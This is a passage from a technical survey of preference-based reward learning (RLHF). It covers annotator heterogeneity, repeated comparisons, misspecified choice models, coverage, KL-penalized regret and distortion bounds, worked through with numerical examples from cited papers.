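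The construction can produce substantial regret, although not where the ratio is largest. With ε = 0.01, hardly any utility is at stake, and the regret is only 0.015. At β = 5 and ε = 0.35, the minority is 42% of the population, and the average utilities are 0.42 for a and 0.20 for every other response. The ratio falls to 2.04, while the regret rises to 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is about the most this construction can produce at that β. This doesn't require an exotic population, only a large minority that cares a great deal about one response and a slightly larger majority that cares about a third as much about avoiding it.

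A win rate of 1/2 could also come from annotators who are all indifferent, in which case any policy would do. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) proves a general version of this for anonymous comparisons, in which nobody records who made which choice. The same win rate can arise from one type of person choosing noisily or from several types who want different things, and no test on anonymous comparisons can distinguish the two. A developer would want to average out the noise in the first case but personalize the model or ask the user in the second.

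### Asking the same annotator again

The proof fails if annotators make several comparisons each and the dataset records who made them. Suppose again that β = 5 and ε = 0.35, and that an annotator's choices are independent given their utilities. If an annotator compares a with another response twice, a wins both times with probability 42%. If they compare two of the other responses twice, the probability that a given one wins both times is 25%. The minority nearly always picks a and the majority usually rejects it, so an annotator's two answers about a agree more often than two coin flips would. A rule that uses these correlations can find the special response.

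Two comparisons per annotator can't show whether a is better or worse than the other responses. Consider the mirror image of this population, in which 42% of annotators get 0 from a and 1 from every other response, and 58% get 0.35 from a and 0 from the others. Now a is the worst response, with an average utility of 0.20 against 0.42 for the others. But as in the original population, a wins half its comparisons, and wins both of an annotator's comparisons with probability 42%. A third comparison per annotator distinguishes the two populations, because a wins all three 41% of the time in the original and 36% of the time in the mirror image.

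Aiyer and Shao (2026) work out the general case in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, where an annotator independently compares the same pair d times on one task. If the annotator picks the first response with probability p, any sequence with w wins and d − w losses for that response has probability p^w·(1 − p)^(d−w), a polynomial in p of degree at most d. Even with unlimited annotators, the data therefore reveal only the first d moments of p across the population. The annotator's utility gap is (1/β)·log(p/(1 − p)), which is not a polynomial, so two populations can share those moments but have different average utility gaps.

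They prove that the largest gap in average utility whose sign d repeats can leave undetermined equals the error of the best degree-d polynomial approximation to the utility gap. At β = 5 and d = 1 this error is 0.21, the regret in the example above. A second repeat does not lower it, as the mirror image illustrates, but after that it shrinks roughly exponentially with d. Ranking responses whose average utilities differ by at least Δ therefore takes a number of repeats proportional to log(1/Δ), and no method can do better.

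One of their methods starts from the identity

log(p/(1 − p)) = Σ (p^k − (1 − p)^k)/k, summed over k = 1, 2, 3, …

The term p^k is the probability of winning the first k comparisons. So an opening streak of three wins scores 1 + 1/2 + 1/3, and three straight losses score the negative of that. The average score over annotators, divided by β, estimates the average utility gap. Cutting the sum off after d repeats introduces a bias that shrinks exponentially with d.

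The limit on repeats depends strongly on β, which is easy to miss behind the logarithm. For a gap of 0.1, the bound on the bias requires a limit of 12 repeats at β = 1 and nearly 380 at β = 5, because decisive annotators produce long streaks. Stopping at random keeps the average number of repeats much lower. In one set of synthetic experiments, the average stayed between 1 and 2.24 per annotator and task.

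Existing datasets contain few comparisons per person. Aiyer and Shao cite the January 2024 data from Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing language models, where about 90,000 users cast 240,000 votes, or fewer than three each on average. Asking someone to repeat a comparison is also useful only if they judge it afresh each time. An annotator who remembers and repeats an earlier answer adds no information, and Gölz and colleagues allow for this possibility.

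Extra comparisons do not help a method that ignores who made them. Gölz and colleagues extend their floor to any number of comparisons per annotator, for every rule that gives at most 1/m probability to a response that loses to each of the others. Raising ε very slightly makes *a*, the best option, lose to each of the others, so the rule must give it almost no probability. The result covers both RLHF and Nash learning. *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (2026) describes the same floor as the best that randomized rules meeting the 1/m condition can achieve.

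### Tasks with several steps

When an agent makes a sequence of decisions, as in playing a game or booking a trip, annotators may compare trajectories (complete sequences of states and actions) or shorter segments. The usual model assigns a reward to each step and applies Bradley–Terry to the difference between the two total rewards.

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, catalogue the changes to the reward that leave various kinds of data unchanged. They call such a change harmless for a given use of the reward if it doesn't change the result of that use. An important example is potential shaping, which adds γΦ(s') − Φ(s) to the reward for every step from s to s', where Φ assigns a number to each state and γ is the discount factor. Over a whole trajectory the added terms cancel, except for −Φ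 at the starting state. If Φ is the same at every starting state, all the totals shift by the same amount, which is the multi-step version of the harmless constant. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) also notes that Bradley–Terry choices determine the totals only up to a constant, which doesn't affect the optimal policy.

| Data, in unlimited amounts | What stays undetermined | Enough to find an optimal policy? |
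|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry comparisons of all segments | Rewards of impossible steps | Yes |
| Bradley–Terry comparisons of whole trajectories | Potential shaping, rewards of unreachable steps | Yes |
| Preferences between lotteries over trajectories | Potential shaping, overall scale, rewards of unreachable steps | Yes |
| Error-free comparisons of all segments | At least the overall scale; in some tasks, everything except the order of the step rewards and which of them are zero | Not always |

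The table applies to one fixed environment and a known β. A learned reward can fail in a new environment, especially if it was inferred from an expert's actions. Suppose an action succeeds half the time. Rewards of 10 for success and −10 for failure average zero, as do rewards of 0 and 0, so the expert behaves the same way under both. If the action succeeds 90% of the time in the new environment, its average reward is 8 under the first pair and 0 under the second. Comparisons of segments avoid this problem because annotators see the outcomes, but these comparisons do not constrain the reward for any step that could not occur during training.

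In the last row of the table, annotators who never make mistakes reveal less than annotators who do. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) gives a simple example. An agent can play safe for a reward of 0, or gamble, with equal chances of winning r_win or losing 10. If r_win = 11, gambling is worth 0.5 on average and is optimal. If r_win = 9, it is worth −0.5 and playing safe is optimal. In both cases, annotators who always prefer the segment with the higher total reward rank winning above playing safe and playing safe above losing, so even unlimited comparisons of this kind can't determine the optimal policy.

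In principle, logistic errors would reveal the difference. An annotator would choose safety over winning about once in 60,000 comparisons if r_win = 11, and once in 8,100 if r_win = 9. All the information about the size of r_win lies in these rare errors, so the conclusion depends on the model describing them correctly. Suppose r_win = 11, but annotators click at random in 1% of comparisons between safety and losing, and in 1.1% of comparisons between winning and safety. If these are the only pairs compared, the fit gives losing a reward of −5.28 and winning 5.19. Gambling then appears to be worth slightly less than playing safe, so the trained agent wrongly plays safe. Skalse and colleagues stress that their results rely on the precise form of the noise, and they leave misspecification for future work.

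Knox and colleagues describe two further gaps that remain even when the noise is logistic. If annotators compare only segments of equal length, adding a constant to the reward of each step cancels out. In a task that can end early, that constant is no longer harmless. An agent that gets −1 per step until it reaches a goal prefers a three-step route to a five-step one. Add 2 to every step, and the totals change from −3 and −5 to 3 and 5, so the agent now delays reaching the goal for as long as it can. (Comparing segments of different lengths would reveal the constant, which is why it is missing from the first row of the table.)

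The other gap is the discount factor γ. Single-step comparisons might show that one step is worth 1 and another 1.5, but not whether an agent should take 1 now or 1.5 one step later. It should wait if γ = 0.9 but not if γ = 0.5.

Knox and colleagues propose a different model, in which annotators judge each segment by how far its decisions fall short of the best available ones. They prove that comparisons of this kind determine the set of optimal policies, even when annotators make no errors. In the gambling example with r_win = 11, annotators would prefer a gamble to playing safe whether or not it won. The model requires annotators to recognize good decisions and disregard luck. In a small delivery game, it predicted people's choices better than the model based on total reward.

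### The worst case over all consistent rewards

A list of ambiguities does not show how much they cost. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, propose a number for this. Each piece of feedback rules out some rewards, and those that survive all of it form the feasible set, F. Let L(r, x) be the loss from choosing x if r is the true reward. When x is a policy, L can be its regret under r. Their measure is

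min over x of max over r in F of L(r, x),

the smallest worst-case loss that any choice can guarantee. Most existing methods instead pick an arbitrary reward from F and optimize it as if it were the true one, which gives no such guarantee.

Suppose the comparisons in the gamble are error-free, and we know that losing costs 10 and winning pays between 0 and 20. Gambling is then worth between −5 and 5 on average. An agent that always gambles, or never does, risks a regret of 5. One that gambles half the time has a regret of at most 2.5, and no policy has a better guarantee, so the measure is 2.5. If further feedback established that winning pays between 9 and 11, the measure would fall to 0.25. The measure's main attraction is that it distinguishes ambiguity that hardly matters from ambiguity that could ruin the policy.

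The guarantee holds only if the true reward belongs to F, and under misspecification it may not. No reward fits the 90% cycle, so F is empty and the maximum over it is undefined. A developer can see this failure. But win rates estimated from real data will almost never match any reward exactly, even when Bradley–Terry is correct, so the developer has to allow some tolerance. If they widen it until some reward fits the cycle, which happens at 40 percentage points, the only rewards that qualify give A, B and C the same value. Every policy is optimal under such a reward, so the measured loss is zero.

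The measure is also zero for the population of Gölz and colleagues. All its win rates are 1/2, so F contains exactly the constant rewards, and the fit is perfect and gives no sign of a problem. Yet with β = 5 and ε = 0.35, the best response has an average utility of 0.42 and all the others have 0.20. The zero wrongly implies that the feedback contains everything needed to choose a policy, because the measure covers only rewards in F, and average utility, which is not constant, lies outside it.

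Letting F contain populations rather than single rewards fixes the minimax idea. If every win rate is 1/2 and β is known to be 5, choosing uniformly at random among the m responses gives the best guarantee, with a worst-case regret of about 0.21·(1 − 1/m). That is 0.11 for two responses and approaches 0.21 as m grows.

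## How an error in the choice model becomes policy regret

Suppose we want to judge policies by a reward r*, such as the annotators' average utility, but the Bradley–Terry fit returns a different reward r̂ because annotators do not choose as the model assumes. The error on each response is e = r̂ − r*. If r* is average utility, we first multiply the utility by β so that both rewards are in the log-odds units of the fit. An error in the assumed win rates causes an error in the reward, which causes a loss for the policy trained on that reward, and both steps can magnify the error.

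### From win rates to rewards

If one response beats another with probability p, and the fit is free to match that rate, it sets the reward gap to log(p/(1 − p)). The slope of this function is 1/(p(1 − p)), which is 4 at a win rate of 50%, 11 at 90% and 101 at 99%. The policy then exponentiates the gap divided by λ. With λ = 0.5, raising the win rate by 0.9 percentage points has these effects:

| Change in win rate | Change in reward gap | Factor applied to the policy's odds |
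|---|---|---|
| 50% to 50.9% | 0.04 | 1.07 |
| 90% to 90.9% | 0.10 | 1.23 |
| 99% to 99.9% | 2.31 | 102 |

The change in the last row is also the hardest to detect. If the stronger response wins 99% of the time, we would expect the weaker one to win once in 100 comparisons. If the stronger response wins 99.9% of the time, the weaker one would most likely not win any.

A wrong choice curve can shrink or stretch large gaps. If an annotator follows Bradley–Terry but clicks at random one time in 50, a true gap of 6.9 produces a win rate of 98.9% instead of 99.9%, and the fitted gap is only 4.5. No true gap can give a fitted gap above 4.6, because the worse response always wins at least 1% of the time. Gaussian errors stretch large gaps instead. If the difference between two errors has standard deviation 1, as before, utility gaps of 1, 2 and 3 give fitted gaps of 1.7, 3.8 and 6.6, so the third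 unit of utility adds 70% more to the fitted gap than the first.

Strong preferences also make the fit unstable on pairs that nobody compared. *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment* (Xu and Kankanhalli, 2024) studies how far one win rate moves when another changes slightly. In its example, response i beats k 99% of the time, and j beats k 98% of the time. Two training runs both reproduce the rate for j over k exactly, but for i over k one learns 99.99% and the other learns 98.01%. Bradley–Terry multiplies the odds, so the original data imply that i beats j 67% of the time, while the first run implies 99.5% and the second implies 50%. (The paper prints 96% for the first run, but its own formula gives 99.5%.) With λ = 0.5 and equal reference probabilities, the first run's reward would give a policy that favours i by about 40,000 to 1, while the second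 run's would leave the two responses almost equally likely. The situation is an ordinary one, in which annotators have compared two good answers, i and j, only with a poor one.

Xu and Kankanhalli prove that the sensitivity has no upper limit for any smooth, symmetric curve that rises strictly from 0 to 1, so changing the curve does not help. The sensitivity equals the curve's slope at the gap between i and j divided by its slope at the gap between i and k, and the second slope approaches zero as the gap between i and k grows. In the limiting case, where a response wins every comparison, the fitted gap is infinite. But the sensitivity becomes extreme only when preferences are extreme. If the two known win rates were spread evenly between 0 and 1, the sensitivity under their Bradley–Terry formula would exceed 2 in about 7% of cases and 10 in only 0.3%.

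### Can a nearly correct model of people give a badly wrong reward?

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove one theorem on each side of this question, but for demonstrations rather than comparisons. A learner watches a person act, assumes a model of how people with a given reward behave, and infers the reward's parameters θ by maximum likelihood. The theorems bound the error in θ, not the regret of a policy.

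The negative theorem applies when actions are continuous, like steering angles. For any assumed model, any dataset and any ε > 0, there is a possible person whose behaviour stays within a KL divergence of ε from the model, in every situation and for every reward, and whose most likely actions are exactly those in the dataset. Yet the squared error in the inferred parameters is more than half the largest squared distance between any two allowed parameter vectors. The proof changes the person's behaviour only at the actions in the dataset. A narrow spike in a probability density barely affects the KL divergence, but the likelihood depends entirely on the density at those actions. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan consider this unlikely in practice, since the person's deviations from the model have to coincide with the data, and actions very close to the observed ones have to be improbable.

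Their positive theorem rules out such spikes. It assumes that the log-probability of every action, as a function of θ, curves downwards at a rate of at least c, both for the real person and for the model. This property is called strong log-concavity. Then

expected squared error in θ ≤ (2/c)·(average KL divergence of the person's behaviour from the model),

where the average is over the situations the person encounters. With c = 0.5 and a divergence of 0.01 nats, the squared error is at most 0.04, so the typical distance from the true parameters is at most 0.2. The bound is linear in the squared distance, so a model that is 100 times closer in KL divergence guarantees only a tenfold improvement in distance. Log-concavity can fail even in a simple navigation task, but in experiments with small grid worlds and the game Lunar Lander, small model errors did not produce large reward errors. This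 held for simulated biases and for a bias estimated from real players.

For a single compared pair with unlimited data, the same inequality follows from the shape of the logistic curve. Here θ is the reward gap, and c is the smallest value of p(1 − p) between the true gap and the fitted one. In the example with one random click in 50, the true win rate is only 0.016 nats from the one that Bradley–Terry predicts, but the fitted gap is wrong by 2.4. Near a win rate of 50%, the same divergence would shift the gap by less than 0.4. The constant 2/c is 8 when preferences are evenly balanced and about 2,000 at a win rate of 99.9%, so the theorem's bound is much weaker when preferences are strong.

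Hong, Bhatia and Dragan analyze error in the reward parameters rather than policy regret because they want rewards that carry over to unknown environments, and in some environments a tiny difference between rewards leads to a large loss. A language model that answers a single prompt has no such environment dynamics, so getting from reward error to policy regret is much easier.

### From rewards to regret

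Let π̂ be the allowed policy with the highest average r̂, and π* the one with the highest average r*. By definition, π̂ scores at least as well on r̂ as π* does. Substituting r̂ = r* + e and rearranging gives

regret = E_π*[r*] − E_π̂[r*] ≤ E_π̂[e] − E_π*[e].

The right side is the average error on the trained policy's responses minus the average error on the best policy's. It cannot exceed the largest value of e minus the smallest. Since adding a constant to r̂ makes no difference, we can shift the errors so that the midpoint of their range is zero. Regret is then at most twice the largest absolute error. If the errors range from −0.3 to 0.5, for example, subtracting 0.1 leaves a largest absolute error of 0.4, so the regret is at most 0.8.

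This bound cannot be improved without further assumptions. Suppose one response has a true reward of 1 and another has a true reward of 0, and the fitted reward is too low for the first by slightly more than 0.5 and too high for the second by the same amount. The policy then picks the second response and loses 1 in true reward. The bound also holds under a cap on the KL divergence, and under a KL penalty if we subtract the same penalty when measuring regret.

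Reward errors that are small on every response guarantee a good policy, but large errors do not necessarily lead to a bad one. For example, a reward equal to 2r* has large errors, but a policy that maximizes it without a penalty has no regret. Similarly, careless clicking on a single pair shrinks the reward gap between the two responses without reversing it.

### Coverage

Training data cannot provide that guarantee, because they show only how the reward behaves on responses drawn from μ. Let ε be the root-mean-square error under μ, the square root of E_μ[e²]. To find the average error of some policy π, reweight the draws from μ by the density ratio π(y)/μ(y) and apply the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality:

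E_π|e| = E_μ[(π/μ)·|e|] ≤ √C(π)·ε, where C(π) = E_μ[(π/μ)²].

C(π) is the mean squared density ratio. It equals 1 when π = μ, and it is 100 for a policy that always gives a response of probability 0.01 under μ. (C(π) − 1 is the chi-squared divergence, up to a factor of 2 in some papers.) Applying the inequality to both policies in the regret bound gives

regret ≤ (√C(π̂) + √C(π*))·ε.

A single rare response shows that the inequality for the average error is tight. Let μ be the reference policy, and suppose the learned reward is correct except on one response of probability 0.0001, where the error is 10. The root-mean-square error on the data is √(0.0001·100) = 0.1. A policy that always gives the rare response has C = 10,000, so the inequality allows an average error of up to 100·0.1 = 10, and the policy's actual average error is also 10. Its KL divergence from μ is log(10,000), or 9.2 nats.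 Suppose the rare response has a true reward of −5 and a learned reward of 5, and every other response has a reward of 0. With a KL penalty of weight λ = 1, the optimized policy gives the rare response 1.5% of the time. At λ = 0.5, it does so 69% of the time, and the average true reward falls to −3.4.

A policy with a KL divergence of K nats from μ has C of at least e^K, so at 10 nats the error can grow by a factor of √C, which is at least 148. C can also be large when K is small. Moving 1% of μ's probability to a response that μ produces once in a million draws gives a KL divergence of only 0.08 nats but raises C from 1 to 101.

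Using the reward model more cleverly cannot remove the dependence on coverage. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) analyse algorithms that sample from a reference policy and use an imperfect reward model to choose a response. They measure the model's error under the reference policy, as above. For any such algorithm and any attainable C of 16 or more, there is a pair of true and learned rewards with error ε for which the algorithm falls short of some policy with coverage at most C by at least ¼·√C·ε. With ε = 0.1 and C = 100, that is a loss of at least 0.25. This lower bound depends only on the coverage of the comparison policy, whereas the upper bound for plain maximization also contains √C(π̂), which pessimistic methods can remove.

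Best-of-N draws N responses from the reference policy and returns the one with the highest learned reward. It can't make any response more than N times as likely as it is under the reference policy, so C is at most N, and the average error is at most √N·ε. With ε = 0.1, this bound is 0.4 for N = 16 and 1 for N = 100. Huang and colleagues prove that the regret can grow like √N·ε, up to logarithmic factors. A small N can also cause regret, because the sample may contain no good response. They show that even with the best choice of N, the guaranteed regret shrinks only as ε^(2/3), but that it shrinks in proportion to ε if the density ratio of the policy that best-of-N is compared with never exceeds a modest limit.

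Coverage still matters when the learner can represent a reward that is nearly right everywhere, because fitting may not select that reward. *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Misspecified Regression with Applications to Reinforcement Learning* (Amortila, Cao and Krishnamurthy, 2024) shows this for least-squares regression on numerical outcomes. Suppose one candidate function is off by 0.05 everywhere, while another is exactly right on 99% of the training distribution and off by 0.5 on the rest. Both have a mean squared error of 0.0025, so if the second function's error were even slightly smaller, least squares would select it, even with unlimited data. If a policy then moves onto the remaining 1%, the error there is ten times the first function's. In general, the squared error can grow by a factor equal to the largest ratio of the policy's density to the training density. Amortila and colleagues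 call this misspecification amplification.

Least squares causes the problem here. The paper's alternative compares two functions only on inputs where they differ by more than a threshold. With a threshold of 0.15, only the 1% of inputs counts in this example, so the method selects the function that is off by 0.05. The method's error does not grow with the density ratio, but its guarantee requires a candidate that is close to the truth on every input.

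### Putting the steps together

We can now bound regret in terms of the error in the choice model. Let κ be the average KL divergence from the true win rates to those Bradley–Terry predicts from r*, over pairs of responses drawn independently from μ. If annotators follow Bradley–Terry with reward r*, then κ = 0. We assume unlimited data and a learner that can represent r*.

The fit minimizes the average divergence, so its win rates are at least as close to the true ones as those predicted from r*. Pinsker's inequality turns a divergence of κ into a root-mean-square difference of at most √(κ/2) in probability. The fitted win rates and those predicted from r* are each within that distance of the truth, so they differ from each other by at most √(2κ). If no two responses differ by more than B under either reward, the logistic curve has a slope of at least s = σ(B)·(1 − σ(B)) throughout, and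 the error in the reward gaps is at most √(2κ)/s. A gap involves two independent draws, and its error has twice the variance of e. After the best constant shift, the root-mean-square error in the reward is therefore at most √κ/s, and

regret ≤ (√C(π̂) + √C(π*))·√κ/s.

Suppose κ = 0.0001 nats, which near a 50% win rate is a discrepancy of 0.7 percentage points. Suppose also that both policies spread their output over a quarter of μ, in proportion to μ, so that C = 4 for each. Regret is then at most 0.20 if B = 1 and at most 2.3 if B = 4. If B = 5, the bound is 6.0, which is useless because regret cannot exceed B. A good choice model and good coverage therefore guarantee a good policy when preferences are mild, but the bound guarantees almost nothing when preferences are strong. Actual regret may be far smaller, because reaching the bound would require the same comparisons to be the worst ones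 at every step of the derivation.

### Why a KL penalty can make the loss quadratic

The bounds so far are proportional to the reward error. If we include the KL penalty in the yardstick, the loss can shrink with the square of the error instead. Call a policy's score on the training objective, with r* as the reward, its penalized value, and let π* now be the policy with the highest penalized value. As we saw when solving that objective, any other policy π̂ falls short of the best one by λ times a KL divergence:

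penalized regret = λ·KL(π̂ ‖ π*).

Penalized regret grows roughly with the square of the error in the learned reward gap. Suppose two responses have equal reference probabilities, the true reward gap is 1 and λ = 1. The optimal policy gives the better response 73.1% of the time. If the learned gap is 0.8, the trained policy gives it 69.0% of the time. This lowers the average true reward by 0.041, but it also lowers the KL divergence from the reference policy by 0.037 nats, so the penalized regret is only 0.004. If the learned gap is 0.6, the error is twice as large and the penalized regret is 0.018, about four times as large. Near the optimum, a small change in the policy changes the reward and the penalty by almost the same amount, so only a second-order difference remains.

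This measure leaves out most of the lost reward, which may seem odd to someone who doesn't consider distance from the reference policy bad in itself. But the identity also covers the usual comparison, between the trained policy and the best policy at the same KL divergence from the reference. That best policy has the same exponential form, for some penalty weight λ'. The two policies have the same penalty, which cancels, so the plain regret in r* is λ' times the KL divergence from the trained policy to the best one. In the two-response example, this regret is zero because learning too small a gap only kept the trained policy closer to the reference policy, and it is still the best policy at that distance.

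Wang, Hong and Wang (2026), in *When Greedy Sampling Explores*, establish exactly where the error matters. In their proof, the penalized regret on a prompt equals

(γ/λ)·(variance of e under π'),

for some γ between 0 and 1, where π' is the policy that the reward r* + γe would produce. The relevant distribution is thus neither μ nor the trained policy, but a policy between the trained and optimal ones. The variance is at most the square of the largest error after the best shift. If that error is 0.1 and λ = 0.5, the penalized regret is at most 0.02, compared with 0.2 from the uniform bound. With λ = 0.02, the quadratic bound is 0.5, and the uniform bound is the better of the two.

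To use an error measured on data, we still have to get from μ to π'. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, exploit the fact that a KL penalty limits density ratios. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no optimal policy can make a response more than e^(1/λ) times as likely as the reference policy does. When μ = π_ref, this gives

penalized regret ≤ (1/λ)·e^(1/λ)·ε².

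| Penalty weight λ | Largest density ratio | Bound when ε = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.007 |
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 0.04 |
| 0.25 | 55 | 0.55 |
| 0.1 | 22,026 | 551 |

Penalized regret cannot exceed 2 on this scale, so the last row is uninformative. A strong penalty protects the policy, but the protection weakens exponentially as developers reduce λ.

When Bradley–Terry is correct, the quadratic form greatly reduces the amount of data needed. The mean squared error falls in proportion to 1/n after n comparisons, so the penalized regret does too. *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF* (2024) was the first paper to prove such a rate, for a method that collects new comparisons in two stages and starts from a reference policy with sufficient coverage. Wu and colleagues prove it for the ordinary procedure on a fixed dataset. With a million candidate rewards, comparisons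 drawn from the reference policy and a 5% chance of failure, their bound guarantees a penalized regret of at most 0.01 after about 200,000 comparisons at λ = 1, or 3 million at λ = 0.5. Halving the target regret doubles these numbers, whereas the older bounds would quadruple them. These results assume that the true reward is among the candidates and that annotators choose by the logistic curve.

### The term that more data does not remove

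Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification*, drop the assumption that the true reward is among the candidates. Instead, some candidate must come within ζ of r* on every prompt and every response. In each of T rounds, a prompt arrives, the current policy gives a response, and the learner sees a noisy numerical reward whose average is r*. The learner fits a reward by least squares, adds a bonus for responses it is uncertain about, and updates the policy with the usual exponential formula. With high probability, the total penalized regret is at most a constant times

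(1/λ)·[d·log(N·T/δ) + T·ζ²].

N is the number of candidate rewards, δ is the allowed probability of failure, and d is the eluder dimension, which measures how often candidates that agree on all past data can still disagree about a new response. Dividing by T gives the average regret per prompt. The first term then shrinks toward zero as T grows, but ζ²/λ remains however much data is collected. With ζ = 0.05, ζ²/λ is 0.005 at λ = 0.5 and 0.025 at λ = 0.1, times the unspecified constant.

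The remainder has the same quadratic form as the bound for a reward with a largest error of ζ, so it is about what we would hope for if the fit found the best candidate. It has no exponential coverage factor, unlike the bounds for a fixed dataset, because the learner collects its own data and deliberately tries uncertain responses. In the proof, Hong, Wang and colleagues bound a sum of squared uncertainties by d and attribute this to a standard counting argument, without carrying it out. But the set of candidates behind those uncertainties widens as T·ζ² grows, so the remainder may need an extra factor that depends on how complex the set is.

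The other assumptions are strong too. The learner must know ζ, or an upper bound on it, because the bonus depends on ζ. If ζ is unknown, Hong, Wang and colleagues suggest running the method with a range of guesses and selecting among them, which adds some regret. The approximation must also hold on every response, including those no sensible policy would give. For tasks with H steps, their bound on the remainder grows as H³, a factor of 1,000 for ten steps, and they do not know whether this growth is necessary. They also leave open heavy-tailed reward errors, errors measured only on the policy's own responses, and learning from comparisons.

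The last of these gaps is the most serious for preference training. A learner trained on numerical rewards sees r* plus noise, so its only systematic error comes from the limited set of candidate reward functions. With comparisons, the fit can miss r* even when r* is one of the candidates. In the example with responses D, E and F, the learner could represent any reward, so ζ was zero, but the fit still ranked the wrong response first.

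## Worst-case loss of average utility when annotators disagree

In the example with D, E and F, the fit's mistake lost more than half of the available average utility. Gölz and colleagues ask how large the distortion can get in their mixed population, where every annotator follows Bradley–Terry with the same β but has their own utilities between 0 and 1. We assume unlimited data and, until we discuss correlated pairs, that the two responses in a comparison are independent draws from μ.

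Without a KL constraint on the policy, distortion grows at most like β², but with one it can grow exponentially in β. According to a later analysis, the exponential growth comes from a mismatch between the comparison data and the reference policy.

### Turning win rates into average utility

A win rate averages a curved function of the annotators' utilities, and average utility is a straight average. To connect the two, Gölz and colleagues trap the curve between straight lines. Write

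t = β/4 and s = σ(β) − 1/2.

For a utility gap d between 0 and 1, the function σ(βd) − 1/2 starts at zero and bends downwards. It therefore lies below its tangent at zero, which has slope t, and above the chord from d = 0 to d = 1, which has slope s:

s·d ≤ σ(βd) − 1/2 ≤ t·d.

For negative gaps, symmetry reverses the two inequalities.

Now take one annotator with utilities u(x) and u(y). If they like x at least as much as y, the tangent gives

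σ(β(u(x) − u(y))) − 1/2 ≤ t·(u(x) − u(y)) ≤ t·u(x) − s·u(y),

where the last step holds because s ≤ t and u(y) is not negative. If they like y more, the chord gives s·(u(x) − u(y)) as the upper limit, and this is again at most t·u(x) − s·u(y). So the same linear bound covers every annotator. Averaging over the population gives the right half of the lemma, and exchanging x and y gives the left half:

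s·AvgUtil(x) − t·AvgUtil(y) ≤ p(x beats y) − 1/2 ≤ t·AvgUtil(x) − s·AvgUtil(y).

The bounds depend on the population only through its average utilities. The proof requires nonnegative utilities, so the choice of zero point matters here, as it does in the definition of distortion.

Let ρ = t/s. If x wins at least half its comparisons with y, the lemma implies that AvgUtil(x) is at least AvgUtil(y)/ρ. At β = 5, t is 1.25, s is 0.493 and ρ is 2.53, so x has at least 39% of y's average utility. When each annotator makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a loss of average utility smaller than a factor of ρ.

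### The loss when the policy can move freely

Without a KL constraint, a fully optimized policy always gives the response with the highest Borda score. Call it x̂, let x* be the response with the highest average utility, and let M be the average utility of responses drawn from μ. Averaging the lemma over rivals drawn from μ gives

Borda(x̂) − 1/2 ≤ t·AvgUtil(x̂) − s·M,

Borda(x*) − 1/2 ≥ s·AvgUtil(x*) − t·M.

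The top Borda score is at least 1/2, so the first line implies M ≤ ρ·AvgUtil(x̂). And because x̂ scores at least as high as x*, combining the two lines gives

t·AvgUtil(x̂) + (t − s)·M ≥ s·AvgUtil(x*).

Replacing M by ρ·AvgUtil(x̂) turns the left side into ρ·t·AvgUtil(x̂). Dividing by s then gives

AvgUtil(x*) ≤ ρ²·AvgUtil(x̂).

At β = 5 the bound is 6.4, so the policy gets at least 16% of the best average utility, regardless of the number of responses or how μ weights them. For large β, ρ is close to β/2 and the bound is close to β²/4.

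The square arises because x̂ and x* are compared only through μ, and each comparison, x̂ with μ and μ with x*, can lose a factor of ρ. Both can lose the full factor only if M is 1/ρ of the best average utility. If the responses in the dataset average 80% of the best, for example, the comparison of x̂ with μ alone limits the distortion at β = 5 to 3.2.

Such a guarantee is possible only because annotators make mistakes. In classical voting theory, people always choose the option they like better, so their choices don't depend on how strongly they prefer it, and the Borda winner can have infinite distortion. As β grows, the model approaches that case and the bound goes to infinity.

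Can the fit really do much worse than the floor? Gölz and colleagues construct a population where it does. Here is a version with round numbers at β = 5:

| Share of annotators | Utility of a | Utility of b | Utility of c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42% | 0.6 | 1 | 0 |
| 33% | 1 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 25% | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Average | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.23 |

Suppose μ puts 98% of its probability on b and splits the rest evenly between a and c. Nearly all comparisons involving a or c are then against b, which a beats 50.3% of the time and c beats 51.4% of the time. So c gets the highest Borda score and the policy always answers c, even though c has the lowest average utility of the three responses. Annotators prefer a to c in 74% of direct comparisons, but these are too rare to change the ranking.

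The loss happens in two steps. Response b has 1.8 times the average utility of c but narrowly loses to it, because 42% of annotators feel strongly about b and the curve flattens for strong preferences. Response a has 1.4 times the average utility of b but barely beats it, for a similar reason. Multiplying the two ratios gives a distortion of 2.5. The regret is 0.35 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the utility at stake is not negligible.

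Shrinking the utility of c and the first two groups together makes the ratio larger, though it also lowers the stakes. In the limit, Gölz and colleagues obtain a distortion of

ρ·[1 − γ + (σ(βγ) − 1/2)/(σ(β) − 1/2)],

where γ is how much less the first group gets from a than from b (0.4 in the table). Any γ strictly between 0 and 1 makes the bracket larger than 1, so with three or more responses ordinary RLHF is always worse in the worst case than the best possible method. If β is large and γ is about log(β)/β, the bracket approaches 2. Since ρ is then about β/2, the distortion is at least (1 − o(1))·β, meaning that its ratio to β is at least a number that tends to 1.

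| β | Floor for every method | Borda winner, proved lower bound | Borda winner, proved upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.08 | 1.12 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 1.31 | 1.45 | 1.72 |
| 5 | 2.53 | 3.48 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 5.00 | 8.03 | 25.0 |

The gap between the two bounds hardly matters when annotators are not very decisive. At β = 10, the bounds differ by a factor of three.

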